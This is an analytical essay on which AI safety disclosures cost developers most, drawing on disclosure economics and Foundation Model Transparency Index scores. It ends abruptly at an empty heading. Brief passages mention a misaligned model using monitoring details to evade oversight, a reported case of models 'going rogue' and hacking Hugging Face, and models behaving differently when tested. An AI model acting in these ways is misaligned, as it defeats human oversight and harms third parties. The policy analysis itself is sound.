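# Which AI safety disclosures are costly to developers and which are nearly free

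## What AI developers can disclose and how disclosure can cost them

Companies that build AI models publish some information about them, including how well a model performs, which uses the company forbids, what tests it ran before release and, occasionally, what went wrong afterwards. Disclosure means giving such information to the public, a regulator or a chosen outside party such as an auditor. Governments, customers and researchers depend on disclosure because they have few other ways to see how a developer works.

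Developers disclose test results more often than details of their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked what 13 large developers had disclosed about their main models. Twelve had published scores from tests of their models' capabilities. Only IBM had named the sources of the data it licensed for training, and eight companies got no credit on any of five questions about their training data, such as its size and languages. Open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, do little better. None of the 16 notable open models covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires.

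Much of this unevenness probably comes down to what each disclosure costs the company that makes it.

### Five kinds of disclosure

The broadest kind is documentation, usually a model card or system card that a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, tests and safeguards. In its card for Llama 4, for example, Meta estimates that training caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions. Documentation also includes safety frameworks, which are published statements of which risks a developer tests for and what it will do at set thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have one, though the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says the frameworks have "weak teeth".

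Evaluation results come from two kinds of tests. Capability evaluations measure how well a model performs tasks, and risk evaluations measure whether it can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. A single result can serve as both. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which, before releasing its Mythos model, published detailed benchmark scores and reported a large leap in the model's hacking ability.

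Data provenance covers where training data came from, how the developer obtained it and who holds rights in it. IBM's list of licensed sources is a rare example of a developer disclosing this.

An incident report describes a harm, a security failure or dangerous model behaviour that has occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had gone rogue and hacked the startup Hugging Face. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site critical of the company, calls the episode the "Hugging Face rogue AI controversy".

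The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Anthropic, AI21 Labs and IBM each publish the default prompt for at least one channel through which people use their models.

Compute and model reasoning are useful comparisons because many developers guard them closely. Compute is the processing power used to build a model. Nine of the 13 companies told Wan and colleagues or the public whose hardware they used, but only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave the amount of compute used in the final training run. Model reasoning is the intermediate text, or chain of thought, that a model writes on the way to an answer. Some developers show it to users, while others summarise or hide it.

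### Four costs

Preparation cost is the staff time and money that a developer needs to collect, check and publish information. Wan and colleagues gave companies four weeks, or up to six on request, to answer 100 questions. Seven of the 23 companies they approached agreed to report, and one that declined said its team was too busy. Much of the time goes on review. METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI models, sent developers a questionnaire. According to a METR staff member in Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, the developers' lawyers and communications staff went over the answers, and redactions then took months. For reports on models that developers use internally, Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to fall at the start, when a developer lists those models and sets up a reporting routine. After that, each report should cost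 fairly little for a company that already produces model cards and evaluation results, because it can draw on them. These are expectations rather than measurements, since their analysis leaves out staff costs.

Competitive cost is what a developer loses when rivals learn from or copy what it discloses. Some of this information is a trade secret, which is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to protect. Other information is sensitive because of what rivals can infer from it. Charnock and colleagues note that saying which model family an internal model belongs to could reveal a new training run well before release, and that saying how much compute goes to internal research could reveal the company's research priorities.

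Legal cost consists of the lawsuits, penalties or tighter regulation that a disclosure makes more likely. A company that names the sources of its training data may help copyright holders sue it. Copyright holders are already suing several developers, and Anthropic settled one such suit, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. A developer that admits its internal models work for long stretches without human review can expect questions from regulators.

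Security cost is the help that a disclosure gives to people who would steal, attack or misuse a model. It varies a lot within a single topic. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which are training methods that shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. Describing the training methods generally exposes no specific weakness, but a detailed description of a monitoring system might show an attacker or a misaligned model how to get past it.

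Embarrassment does not fit any of these definitions exactly. It is easiest to treat as a loss of sales or trust, which means also considering how disclosure can increase them.

### Net cost

A developer can gain from disclosure as well as lose. Net cost takes both into account:

net cost = preparation cost + competitive cost + legal cost + security cost − gains such as sales or trust

A disclosure is nearly free when its net cost is close to zero or negative, not counting the cost of obtaining the information. For capability evaluations, that excluded cost is high. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, need substantial computing infrastructure and careful choices of method, and Charnock and colleagues describe both benchmarks as difficult to run reliably. But a developer has to measure its model anyway, if only to know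 whether training worked. By the time of release it has already spent the money, and publishing the scores only requires adding a table to a web page. The scores show investors, journalists and customers that the model beats its competitors. The net cost of publishing is therefore probably negative, which is consistent with 12 of the 13 companies doing so.

Risk evaluations use similar staff and machines to capability evaluations, but only four of the 13 companies had run them before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could increase a company's liability and lead to lawsuits from customers harmed by those risks, while capability scores help sell the product. This explanation is plausible, but their count cannot confirm it because it does not distinguish companies that never ran the tests from those that ran them and did not publish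 the results.

The gains from disclosure also depend on who the customers are. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, and may want to know about the training data. IBM sells to such businesses, so data provenance is partly a selling point, and it advertises its Granite models by contrasting them with models "trained on pirated data". A company that sells image generation to the public would gain much less from disclosing the same information, and if its sources were legally doubtful, disclosure would harm it far more. The net benefit of any kind of disclosure therefore varies across the industry.

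### Detail, audience and timing

The cost of a disclosure also depends on how much detail the developer gives, who receives it and when. All three affect the cost of disclosing a list of training-data sources, for example.

The least detailed list of training data gives only the proportions of web text, computer code, books and so on. A rival learns a little from this, but a novelist cannot tell whether the model was trained on her novels. A fuller version names the largest sources, which is what Wan and colleagues now ask for. Companies had disclosed nothing on several such topics in earlier years, so after talking to them the researchers cut the request to the top five sources of each type. Rights holders can search a complete list for their own work, competitors can use it to assemble a similar dataset, and attackers can learn which websites to seed with text meant to corrupt the next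 model. The legal cost probably jumps when the list first names something an owner can recognise, rather than rising steadily with detail, because the name of a pirate library might give someone grounds to sue and the word "books" does not.

Now suppose the developer gives the complete list to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, or makes a confidential filing, a disclosure to a regulator or auditor that stays out of public view. Rivals and novelists don't see the list unless someone leaks it, which removes most of the competitive cost and much of the legal cost. Some legal cost remains because a regulator who reads that the developer took books from a pirate library can act on it. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality likewise limits the public damage from disclosing weak internal safety practices but can't stop the regulator from thinking less of the developer.

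METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how much more developers may disclose to an outside assessor than to the public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. None of them would have published all of this. Each could redact its own non-public information and could withdraw silently at any point before approving what METR would publish about it. METR says that it held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected its judgement calls. The arrangement made disclosure less risky for the developers, partly because the public learned less. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency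 Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a general shift towards private disclosure in both voluntary commitments and recent laws.

Delaying disclosure reduces the competitive harm to a developer more than the legal risk. If a developer publishes its complete list of training data sources a year after release, rivals have moved on and the developer may be training on different data, so the competitive harm is smaller. The legal risk barely changes, because a copyright owner in the United States has three years to sue. Charnock and colleagues recommend a short delay in publishing some competitively sensitive information, with auditors and regulators seeing it first.

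Publishing safety results late can defeat the purpose. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about its safety testing. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* complains that in those weeks nobody outside Google could tell whether it had tested the model or whether the model had dangerous abilities. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 at all.

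Laws differ in how much detail developers must disclose, to whom and when. California's SB 53, which followed the expert-written California Report on Frontier AI Policy, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and send the state quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act also requires a framework, as well as confidential quarterly summaries on internal use. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of theirs.

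### The argument over how large the costs are

People who follow AI developers closely disagree about how costly disclosure is. *What AI companies should do* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), posted on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, proposed a list of actions for responsible developers, and commenters argued about transparency. One commenter, Orpheus16, held that many helpful forms of transparency are "not that costly". The commenter argued that reporting dangerous findings to the government, keeping a whistleblower channel and letting officials ask questions would take little staff time, and that developers already planned to collect most of the information. In this view, the main risk to companies was that the government might regulate them if it understood how dangerous the industry expects AI to become.

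Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that the drawbacks for developers depend on the type of transparency, and doubted that safety regulation was the main one. He said a better-informed government might do other things that a company would hate, such as merging the developers into a national programme to build AI faster. Strong whistleblower rules could lead to leaks. Public talk about risk damages a company's reputation, and independent inspectors may come to disagree with the company about what is safe. Orpheus16 replied that leaks of the information most useful to a government would do little damage, because officials can learn that a model has a dangerous ability without learning how the company built it. Orpheus16 still thought regulation was the largest drawback, but with less confidence than before.

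Orpheus16 and Greenblatt were partly considering different kinds of disclosure. The examples that Orpheus16 described as placing little burden on companies mostly involve giving information to the government, much of which the company already planned to collect. These disclosures reveal little to competitors and require little extra staff work, so the main remaining risk to the company is regulation. Orpheus16 also wanted companies to publish forecasts of their models' capabilities and discuss publicly how AI might cause harm, and agreed with Greenblatt that public steps could hurt companies immediately. Planned Obsolescence favors the most extensive disclosure, in which everyone could see what any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs. It acknowledges that companies would have to give up "ludicrously valuable IP" and that the United States would lose much of its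 lead over China.

Charnock and colleagues' view is closer to Orpheus16's. They examined four categories of information about models that developers use internally and concluded that companies can manage most of the risks of disclosure. They list the disclosures they think are most valuable relative to their cost, including which safeguards are in place and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. But their conclusion relies heavily on sending the sensitive details to regulators and auditors, so it supports confidential filing more than publication. None of these writers quantifies any of the costs.

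Stein-Perlman added that a developer that knows itself to be responsible may reasonably decide against costly forms of transparency, so the more responsible a company seems, the more sympathy its silence deserves. Orpheus16 accepted the principle but thought that no existing company had earned that much trust. The principle is also hard to apply because outsiders judge how responsible a developer is largely from what it discloses.

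## What economic theory predicts about silence

When a developer publishes nothing on a topic, outsiders must interpret its silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that firms gain nothing from withholding information, even when it is bad. If the argument held for AI developers, they would already publish everything buyers care about, and disclosure laws would be unnecessary. Developers don't publish all of this, and much of the later theory is about why firms withhold information.

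### How silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and buyers can't see inside. The seller may leave the label blank, write the exact number or write something like "at least three apples", but may not lie. Buyers take a blank label to mean an empty box, because a seller with any apples would have said so. They take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing seven. Buyers pay only for the worst contents that fit the label, so the seller does best by writing the true number.

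The same reasoning applies step by step to many firms. Suppose their quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, each firm knows its own quality, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no firm discloses, buyers pay 0.5 for all of them, so every firm above 0.5 gains by disclosing. Once those firms disclose, buyers know that the silent firms are all below 0.5 and pay them their average quality, 0.25. Firms between 0.25 and 0.5 then disclose too, and the price for silent firms drops to 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the firm at 0 has nothing to gain by disclosing.

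Buyers who can follow this reasoning will assume the worst of a silent firm immediately, without going through these rounds. Grossman's seller is a monopolist whom buyers have never dealt with before and never will again, which gives it the strongest incentive to mislead them. Buyers still assume the worst if it stays silent. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gets the same result for a salesman who holds several facts about a product and chooses which to report.

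The argument assumes that outsiders can check the firm's claims and know that it has the information. It also assumes that the firm cares what outsiders think of it now, and that outsiders agree on which results are good and suspect the worst when one is missing. Finally, it assumes that disclosure is free. Grossman warned that the argument fails otherwise, and advised readers to treat its policy implications "with extreme caution".

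### A fixed cost of disclosure

Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, restates a model he first published in 1983, in which a firm pays a fixed cost to disclose. He considers competitive cost the most compelling example. The firm now compares its true quality minus the cost, c, with the price that buyers pay for a silent firm. Call the quality at which a firm is indifferent t. Every firm below t stays silent, and the average quality of those firms is t/2, so:

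t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

| Cost of disclosing (c) | Firms that stay silent | What buyers pay for a silent firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 0.1 | the worst fifth | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | the worst four-fifths | 0.4 |
| 0.5 or more | all | 0.5 |

When disclosure costs 0.4, a firm with a quality of 0.7 gets 0.4 by staying silent and only 0.3 by disclosing, even though it is well above average. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford course, gives the general rule that disclosure stops once the cost reaches the gap between the best possible quality and the average. When nearly all developers withhold something, such as the amount of compute in the final training run, the model suggests that disclosing it is costly and that one company's silence reveals little about that company.

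The competitive cost of disclosure also tends to fall as information ages. Zhu points out in slides on the 1983 model that a falling cost lowers the threshold for disclosure, which could explain why firms report some things late. If the cost in the example drops from 0.4 to 0.1 over a year, every firm between 0.2 and 0.8 starts to disclose. A developer that withholds its training methods only because rivals would copy them should therefore be willing to describe them once rivals have caught up. If it still withholds them, it probably has another reason.

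The model's most obvious weakness is that it treats the cost of disclosure as the same whatever the news is. Smith suggests asking whether good news for the firm is also good news for its competitors. A benchmark score that shows a large lead may discourage rivals, which gives the firm a second reason to publish it, but rivals can use a training method that works well. In a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer that Smith summarises, the firm may disclose only middling results because its best ones would provoke the most damaging response. Some of the developers that say least about their methods may have the best ones.

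Firms also have a reason to promise silence in advance. Buyers' estimates average 0.5 across all firms whether or not anyone discloses, so disclosure gains the firms nothing overall and they lose what they pay for it. At a cost of 0.1, four-fifths of firms disclose, for an average loss of 0.08 per firm. Before learning its own quality, each firm would therefore expect to do better if it could commit to never disclosing. This holds only if disclosure affects nothing but what buyers pay. If it also helps someone fix a dangerous model, society gains a benefit that isn't counted in the firms' profits.

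### When only bad news is costly

The cost of disclosure is fixed in that model, but legal costs often fall mainly on firms with bad news, such as a developer that took its training data from a pirate library.

Suppose that disclosure costs 0.4, as before, but only for firms with a quality below 0.5. Firms in the better half can disclose for free, and they all do. Buyers then know that every silent firm is in the worse half, and pay 0.25 for it. A firm at 0.45 would keep only 0.05 if it disclosed, so it stays silent, as does the rest of the worse half.

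With a fixed disclosure cost of 0.4, three in eight silent firms are better than average. With liability for bad news, none are, however heavy the liability, because the better half of firms never pays it. Any liability of 0.25 or more keeps the whole worse half silent. Below 0.25, the two kinds of cost have identical effects. At 0.1, for example, only the worst fifth of firms stays silent.

When a developer withholds information for legal reasons, readers should suspect bad news. If a company refuses to list its data sources because it fears copyright suits, the list probably contains grounds for one. Readers can infer much less from silence for competitive reasons, because good developers may be silent too. Companies therefore have an incentive to blame competition whatever the real reason. In the example, buyers who believe that explanation pay 0.4 for a silent firm, and buyers who suspect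 liability pay 0.25.

This inference is weaker in practice than in the model. Defending a lawsuit is expensive even for a company that wins, and the law on training with copyrighted material is contested, so a developer that believes it acted lawfully may still keep quiet. To that extent, legal cost behaves like a fixed cost. Readers can also infer bad news only about whatever the law penalises. A developer that used pirated novels has a copyright problem, but its silence about them is not evidence of whether its model can help someone build a weapon.

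Liability can also lead firms to disclose too much. Grossman describes a seller who expects buyers to sue over any fact it left out. To protect itself, the seller discloses so much irrelevant information that buyers can no longer work out how good the product is.

### When outsiders don't know whether the information exists

Companies also withhold information that rivals couldn't use. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers would do this when the information would affect their firm's share price but not its future earnings. One explanation is that outsiders don't know whether a manager has the information, and a manager who lacks it can't prove they lack it.

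A safety test makes a good example. Suppose a share u of developers never ran the test, and the rest ran it and know their result, which again lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Publishing is free. The silent group then contains all the untested developers, whose average quality is 0.5, and the tested ones that scored below some threshold t, whose average is t/2. A developer is indifferent when its result equals the average quality of the silent group:

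t = [u × 0.5 + (1 − u) × t × t/2] ÷ [u + (1 − u) × t]

If half of the developers never ran the test, the threshold t is about 0.41. Developers that scored below it can stay silent and look the same as those that never ran the test, and about 29% of the silent group is hiding a result. If only a fifth never ran it, the threshold falls to about 0.31 and more than half of the silent group is hiding a result. Silence therefore looks worse as testing becomes more common. Smith proves that the threshold is always below the average, so a developer with an above-average result always publishes it.

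The explanation fits risk evaluations well, because outsiders often can't tell whether a company that published none had run any. If publishing were free, the silent companies would be a mix of those that had not tested and those that had done badly. A list of each company's tests, even without results, would help readers tell the two groups apart and make it much harder for a company to withhold a particular result.

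Smith recommends the cost model for settings where the firm clearly has the information, and Dye's model for settings such as drug trials, where outsiders may not know whether a result has arrived. AI disclosures divide in a similar way. A developer certainly knows its own system prompt and roughly how much compute it used, so its silence about them must come from some cost of disclosing or the lack of any benefit. But it may well not know whether its model can help a novice make a pathogen, and it may have missed an incident. Data provenance falls in between, since a developer knows where it got its data but may never have worked out who owns the rights to it.

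### Can outsiders check the claims?

Unravelling works for apples because a buyer can count them. Grossman contrasts this with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague for anyone to check. Some AI disclosures are easy to check, since anyone with access to a model can rerun a public benchmark, and anyone can download an open model and test it. But a developer's claim that it removed personal data from its training set, or that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, is almost as hard to check as the doctor's unless an auditor can look inside the company. Dye (1986) likewise acknowledges in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* that the paper's results depend on managers being able to make verifiable announcements.

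In Milgrom's main model, the buyer can verify both what the seller reports and the statement "I have reported everything I know". No reader of a model card can verify that the developer has reported everything it knows. A developer might run a test on five versions of a model and report only the best result, and every number in the card would still be accurate.

Readers also have limited time. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in fewer facts than the salesman has. In the equilibrium he finds, the salesman reports the most favourable facts and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This selective disclosure requires neither dishonesty nor any cost of publishing. A developer that fills a launch post with its six best benchmarks does the same. A sensible reader assumes the omitted results are no better, but still doesn't learn what they were.

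Grossman suggests that when nobody can check a seller's claims, the seller can guarantee an outcome that everyone can observe. A buyer can't easily verify how well a car was built but can see when it breaks down, and a manufacturer that knows its cars are good can afford to offer a full warranty. Similarly, a developer that won't list its data sources could promise to cover any copyright damages its customers have to pay, which would reassure them without revealing anything to rivals. Such a promise would be much harder to write for a catastrophe, because the damages might exceed everything the company owns. Grossman was surprised that warranties weren't more common even for ordinary products, and observed that people who sell burglar alarms don't sell theft insurance.

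### Do readers draw the right conclusion from silence?

The models also assume that readers are suspicious enough of silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The other player guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was closer to the truth. Players tended to reveal high numbers and withhold low ones, and when the number was withheld, the guesses were too high on average. Players with low numbers therefore benefited from staying silent, though the game was far simpler than reading a system card.

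Professional investors and regulators are probably more suspicious than experimental subjects, but they first have to notice that something is missing. Grossman accepts that a disclosure law might help when buyers have "no idea of what to ask", and gives the example of a house with many possible defects. Knowing what to ask about a new AI model is at least as difficult. For example, few customers would think to ask whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

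Many customers may not care how risky a model is. Milgrom's model has an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores everything the salesman reports and the salesman reports nothing useful. He dismisses it as unnatural, because a buyer would not ignore precise information relevant to the purchase. But an AI model's ability to help with bioweapons may be irrelevant to a customer choosing a coding assistant, since the harm would fall mostly on other people. If customers won't pay more for a safer model, a developer with excellent risk results gains little by publishing them, and the unraveling that would push other developers to disclose never starts. This may explain more of the silence about risk than any of the costs of disclosure do.

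Readers can also disagree about what counts as good news. When Anthropic reported that Mythos was much better at hacking, an investor could read it as progress and a regulator as a warning. The basic models have a single audience with a single ranking of results, so they give little guidance about a disclosure that pleases one audience and alarms another.

Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news voluntarily, and do so more often than the standard models can explain. These models assume that managers care only about the current share price. Real managers may also want a reputation for candour, or fear lawsuits if someone else reveals the news later. AI developers have both motives too.

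### The incentive not to test

A developer that dislikes the options it would face after a bad test result can avoid them by not running the test. Verrecchia notes that a manager is sometimes best off committing never to become informed, and cites work by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite on how a duty to report affects the decision to gather information.

With the earlier numbers, such a duty could discourage testing. Suppose a law requires developers to publish the result of every safety test they run, and a result below 0.5 brings legal costs of 0.4. Outsiders can see which developers haven't tested and treat them as average, so a developer that doesn't test gets 0.5. A developer that tests also gets 0.5 on average, but has a one-in-two chance of losing 0.4. That lowers its expected payoff by 0.2 to 0.3, so no developer would test.

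Now suppose that publication is voluntary, that the legal costs still apply to any bad result a developer publishes, and that outsiders can't tell who has tested. If outsiders expect everyone to test, they pay 0.25 for a silent developer, as in the liability example. A developer that doesn't test has nothing to publish and gets 0.25. One that tests can publish a good result and withhold a bad one, which gives it 0.5 on average. It will test if the test costs less than the difference of 0.25.

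Developers may therefore test more but hide bad results when disclosure is voluntary, and test less when it is compulsory. The drop in testing depends heavily on outsiders assuming that an untested model is average. Developers would lose most of their incentive to avoid testing if customers or regulators assumed the worst about untested models, or if the law required them to run the tests as well as disclose the results.

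Voluntary disclosure also affects which tests developers run. Verrecchia describes a model by Suil Pae in which a manager may spend too much gathering information, because they can publish good news and withhold bad news. In AI, this incentive would favour capability benchmarks, which have commercial uses anyway.

Developers can't avoid learning about some dangerous abilities, because they need to know whether a model writes good code, and a model that is good at finding bugs is often good at exploiting them. The incentive to stay ignorant is stronger for tests with no commercial use, such as a trial of whether novices can make a pathogen with the model's help. A developer may also run an easy version of a test that it expects to pass, so that it learns little about the danger but can report having tested for it. Outsiders seldom see a decision to skip a test or run a weak one, so it is hard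 to measure how often developers do either.

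## What developers publish without being made to

Outsiders can't see which tests a company skipped, but they can count what it publishes. The fullest count is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere have run since 2023. Wan and colleagues released the third edition in December 2025. In July 2026 it was still the newest edition on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the results page of the Center for Research on Foundation Models. This edition covers each company's main model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which their developers have since replaced.

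Most of the disclosures the index counts were voluntary, though companies have legal reasons to publish a few of the items, such as terms of use. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with penalties a year later, but Wan and colleagues doubt that these duties changed how much companies published.

### How the scoring works

Wan and colleagues wrote 100 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, each with a standard for what counts as an answer. The questions cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power (34 questions), the model itself (30), and how people use it and how the company responds (36). Seven companies wrote their own reports. For the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the researchers and an AI agent searched the companies' public documents.

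Two researchers scored each of the 1,300 answers separately. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then received its draft scores and had a week to send a first reply. Each company clarified, corrected or added to an average of 19 answers, and the average score rose by almost 10 points.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM came first with 95, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14 each.

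Some points are easy to earn. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives the company the point for how it acquires data because Claude 4's system card lists public web pages, third parties, paid contractors, users who opted in and text that Anthropic generated itself. That list would be of little use to a copyright holder. A company can also earn some points by admitting that it doesn't do something. The scoring rules in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* would give a developer a point for stating that it has no bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws.

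### What is common and what is rare

| What the company publishes | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 |
| Change log | 13 |
| Permitted and prohibited uses | 13 |
| Capability evaluations at release | 12 |
| Compute provider | 9 |
| List of the risks it considered | 9 |
| Protections against theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters) | 8 |
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 |
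| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Outside parties it hired to assess risks | 5 |
| Risk evaluations at release | 4 |
| Tests of whether mitigations work | 3 |
| Default system prompt | at least 3 |
| Compute used in the final training run | 2 |
| Cost of building the model | 2 |
| Capability evaluations that outsiders can reproduce | 2 |
| Risk evaluations that outsiders can reproduce | 1 |
| Sources of licensed data | 1 |
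| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

The most common disclosures have no downside for developers, and some benefit them. Terms of use set out who is liable for what, which Wan and colleagues point out can help a company defend itself in court. Change logs make the product easier to build on. Disclosing the compute provider was easy for the six established technology firms in the index, because they all train on their own machines and only had to name themselves. Three of the seven startups named a provider.

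Almost all developers publish capability scores, but few publish the information needed to check them. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to rerun their tests. No company reported train-test overlap, which is how many of the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Without that figure, readers can't tell how much of a high score reflects memorization rather than skill.

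IBM published nothing about overlap between its training data and test questions, even though it earned every available point on training data. It had already accepted whatever competitive and legal risks come with describing that data, so the remaining deterrents are the work of searching it for test questions and the chance that the result would make IBM's scores look worse. IBM may never have done the search, in which case it had nothing to publish.

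Risk disclosures also become rarer as they get more detailed. Nine companies list the risks they considered, four publish results at release, three show whether their mitigations (measures to reduce those risks) make a difference, and only IBM lets outsiders reproduce its risk tests. OpenAI earned its point on mitigations by comparing o3 with a version that hadn't learned to refuse dangerous requests, using tests that included planning for biological attacks. The scorers noted that this showed the safeguards' combined effect and didn't evaluate some of the training methods separately. A company commits to very little by listing risks, but a comparison like OpenAI's can show that a safeguard fails.

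Average scores by topic follow a similar pattern. Companies earned 69% of the available points on both how they release models and acceptable use, but 32% on risks, 26% on compute and 15% on the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages. They also disclosed little about what happens after release, earning 25% on usage data. Scores within a topic can vary widely. On compute, IBM and Writer got full marks and no other company reached half.

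### System prompts and incidents

Three companies are known to publish a default system prompt. Six others got three of the four points on model behaviour, and the published averages don't show which point they missed, so the true number could be well above three. Publishing a prompt takes almost no preparation, so any reluctance to do it would be about competition or security.

The index is a poor guide to incident disclosure because companies earn points for publishing a policy, not for reporting incidents. A company gets the point for security incidents if it explains how to report one, how quickly it will respond, and when and whether it will disclose the result. OpenAI earned this point with an encrypted reporting channel, an on-call team and a public status page. It didn't get the point for misuse incidents, where someone uses the model to cause harm, because it had published no equivalent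 policy. IBM got both points. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI got none of the seven points for monitoring after release, so at most nine of the 13 companies had a qualifying policy on security incidents and at most eight had one on misuse.

Anthropic's incident reporting goes further in practice than in policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists no framework for reporting serious incidents at the company, but does list detailed public reports from March and August 2025 on people who tried to misuse Claude. It also quotes a promise to notify the US government if a model needs stronger protections than the second level of Anthropic's safety scale. A reader would learn more about what had gone wrong from the two misuse reports than from a well-written reporting policy.

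### The reasons companies give

Companies increasingly explain why they withhold information, though seldom at length. Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 of the 100 indicators, that the information is proprietary and withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Amazon acknowledged not disclosing 33 items.

Google was more specific about some of its 30. It said that describing training data could help people poison it, and that figures on compute and architecture could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer the model. It withheld the total cost of development as confidential business information. For environmental impact, it cited the lack of a standard measurement method.

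In these answers, companies mostly cite competition and security. None mentions a fear of lawsuits, although Wan and colleagues think that copyright litigation discourages companies from describing their data. This omission is weak evidence that companies don't fear lawsuits, since they have an incentive to blame competition instead. Their answers are better evidence about compute, where the legal risk is small.

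Google argued that exact compute numbers "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". IBM and Writer published theirs, but their models were so cheap that a rival would learn little of value from the budgets. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run, and Writer put the cost of its own model at $7–8 million. According to Wan and colleagues, developers say the least about compute for the models that outsiders believe used the most. This fits Google's explanation, although large companies may just be more guarded about everything.

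### Why rarity is an imperfect measure of cost

A disclosure's rarity in the table is an uncertain guide to how much it burdens developers, because companies differ widely in what they publish. IBM got all 34 points for what goes into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral got none. Wan and colleagues conclude from such gaps that a company's priorities matter more than pressures common to the whole industry.

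The type of customer probably explains part of the gap. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, against about 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers, and about 23 for Meta and Midjourney, which the researchers class as consumer companies. Still, Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39, and one company that declined to take part said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for firms that sell to businesses. IBM and Writer also gained points on usage partly by disclosing that they don't know how customers use their models, which is honest and useful and doesn't require them to give anything up.

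Disclosure also depends on effort. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the rest averaged 25. Some of this gap is an artefact, since a company that fills in the form can reveal things that nobody could have found by searching. Wan and colleagues checked this by comparing scores on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log or downloadable weights. The gap there was smaller, at 4.6 points against 3.5. So the companies that answered were somewhat more open to begin with, and filling in the form widened the difference.

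I would not go as far as separating choice from cost, however.

Companies in similar businesses tend to disclose the same things, as we would expect if each disclosure costs them about the same. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same score on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI did with two exceptions. Alibaba and DeepSeek got the same score on 88. But the companies may also be copying each other, or they may all want to avoid the bottom of the ranking without taking on the costs of reaching the top. Wan and colleagues give this last explanation for the middling scores of the big American developers.

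Comparing topics within one company is safer than comparing companies, because the customers and the management are the same throughout.

| Share of points earned | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Compute | 0% | 0% | 44% | 22% |
| Basic facts about the model, such as its size | 25% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
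| Mitigations | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Anthropic and OpenAI publish a fair amount about risk and almost nothing about how they build their models, while DeepSeek and Meta do roughly the reverse. DeepSeek and Meta let anyone download their models, so they would gain nothing by keeping the size or architecture secret. Their low scores on risk are harder to interpret because the two companies may not have run the tests. For Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep their weights private, it is fairly clear that disclosing risk results harms them less, on balance, than disclosing facts about data and compute would. Training data is the one topic on which all four say very little.

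### The fall from 58 to 41

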